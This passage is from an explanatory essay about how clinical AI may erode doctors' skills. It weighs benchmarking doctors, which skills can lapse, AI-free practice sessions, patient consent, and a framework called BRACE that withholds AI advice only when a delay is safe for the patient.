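Greengrass disagrees with Ong and colleagues, who wrote the aviation article, about who should see a doctor's results. Ong and colleagues want hospitals to benchmark doctors, as the UK's diabetic eye-screening programme does with the people who grade its images. Greengrass wants to keep the records from managers, because doctors who expect to be judged will hide their doubts, and the system can't help with doubts they hide. But then a hospital wouldn't learn from BRACE that a doctor could no longer work safely alone. Greengrass would rely on the usual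 checks on competence to detect that. But Ong and colleagues say hospitals don't routinely measure how well doctors diagnose after they pass their specialty exams.

### Which skills can safely lapse

These proposals assume the skills are worth keeping. Keren, Desai and West argued in JAMA in 2026 that effort builds expertise, which suggests that doctors who are spared the effort will lose some of it. Others reply that medicine has always given up old skills.

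In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen and fix a problem if something went wrong. But 15 or 20 years later, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen. *Artificial Intelligence developments in medical education* similarly compares the fear of losing access to AI with an imagined fear that doctors would come to depend on the newly invented stethoscope and then lose it.

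The American Medical Association and the Digital Medicine Society take a similar view in a framework for doctors, described in TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*. They don't aim to preserve every task doctors now perform. TechTarget also reports on another JAMA article from 2026, which goes much further and argues that for tasks such as diagnosis, AI alone is likely to provide better care than doctors do, whether or not they use AI. Two of its writers, the head of Curai Health and the founder of the investment firm Khosla Ventures, have a commercial interest in this being true. But the trial by Everett and colleagues gives the claim some support, since doctors with AI did no better than AI alone.

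If AI alone does better than a doctor using AI, the doctor's changes to its answers will do more harm than good on average. Even then, a hospital would need someone to take over when the AI was down, and some doctors might be good at spotting particular kinds of error.

Chehade's example suggests that a skill can lapse when doctors have another way to do what it was for. Surgeons had less need to open the abdomen once they had found another way to handle the complications. A hospital with a reliable backup for its AI could also worry less about outages. But a backup wouldn't help with mistakes that nobody noticed, such as a missed cancer. So the skills most worth keeping are probably those that doctors need to check the AI, such as searching an image themselves.

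The law also relies on these skills. Strong and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively monitor them and intervene. Such oversight depends on doctors being able to tell when to override the AI.

### Teaching at a patient's expense

Some patients already receive slower or less skilful care from trainees so that later patients will have good doctors. Most people accept this because doctors need practice to become experts, and because a supervisor can step in. A qualified doctor working without AI usually has no supervisor, so her patient has less protection than a trainee's patient.

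The AI could sometimes act as the supervisor. A radiologist could read a scan alone, then check the AI's marks before signing the report. She would get practice with only a short delay for the patient. This is a strong argument for having doctors decide first wherever the AI can check the decision before anyone acts on it. Deciding first is harder in colonoscopy, because the endoscopist would have to go back to look at anything only the AI had detected. Doctors might also search less carefully if they know the AI will check their work.

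Consent is more difficult. If the AI clearly helps, patients have good reason to want to know that it will be off. But if asked, many would presumably refuse, leaving the doctor to practise on people who didn't understand the question or felt unable to say no. A surprise break makes consent harder still, because the doctor can't warn patients about a break she doesn't know is coming.

The case for asking patients to consent to care without AI is weaker when the AI's benefit is in doubt. Since the US guideline takes no position on AI in colonoscopy, a hospital could reasonably regard a colonoscopy without it as normal care. Withholding a tool that had been shown to save lives would be harder to defend.

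Ong and colleagues cite a large international survey in which patients preferred doctors to lead when AI helped with a diagnosis. This suggests that patients value doctors' judgement, but not that they would give up the AI's help to preserve it.

Hospitals could spread the risk of AI-free sessions more fairly by choosing the sessions at random. Every patient would then run the same small risk, and any of them might one day need a doctor who can manage without AI. If the sessions always took place at the same clinic, its patients would bear all the risk. But this argument works only if the sessions preserve skill. Until someone shows that they do, the sessions would be easier to justify in a trial that patients had agreed to join.

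Pilots practise in good weather, and doctors could likewise practise without AI on patients for whom a mistake would be easy to correct. But these cases may be easier and so teach doctors less. It can also be hard to tell in advance which cases are safe, since a routine screening patient may turn out to have cancer.

Under BRACE, the system must never withhold information to help the doctor learn if the delay could put the patient at greater immediate risk. Greengrass's examples are a suspected stroke that doctors could still treat with clot-dissolving drugs, a steady fall in blood pressure, and a dangerously high potassium level that the doctor hasn't noticed. The doctor can also ask for the advice at any time.

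That rule works only while the AI is running. If the AI is switched off completely for a session, nothing will alert the doctor to the potassium result. A hospital could instead keep the AI running in the background and let it interrupt her only when it finds something dangerous.
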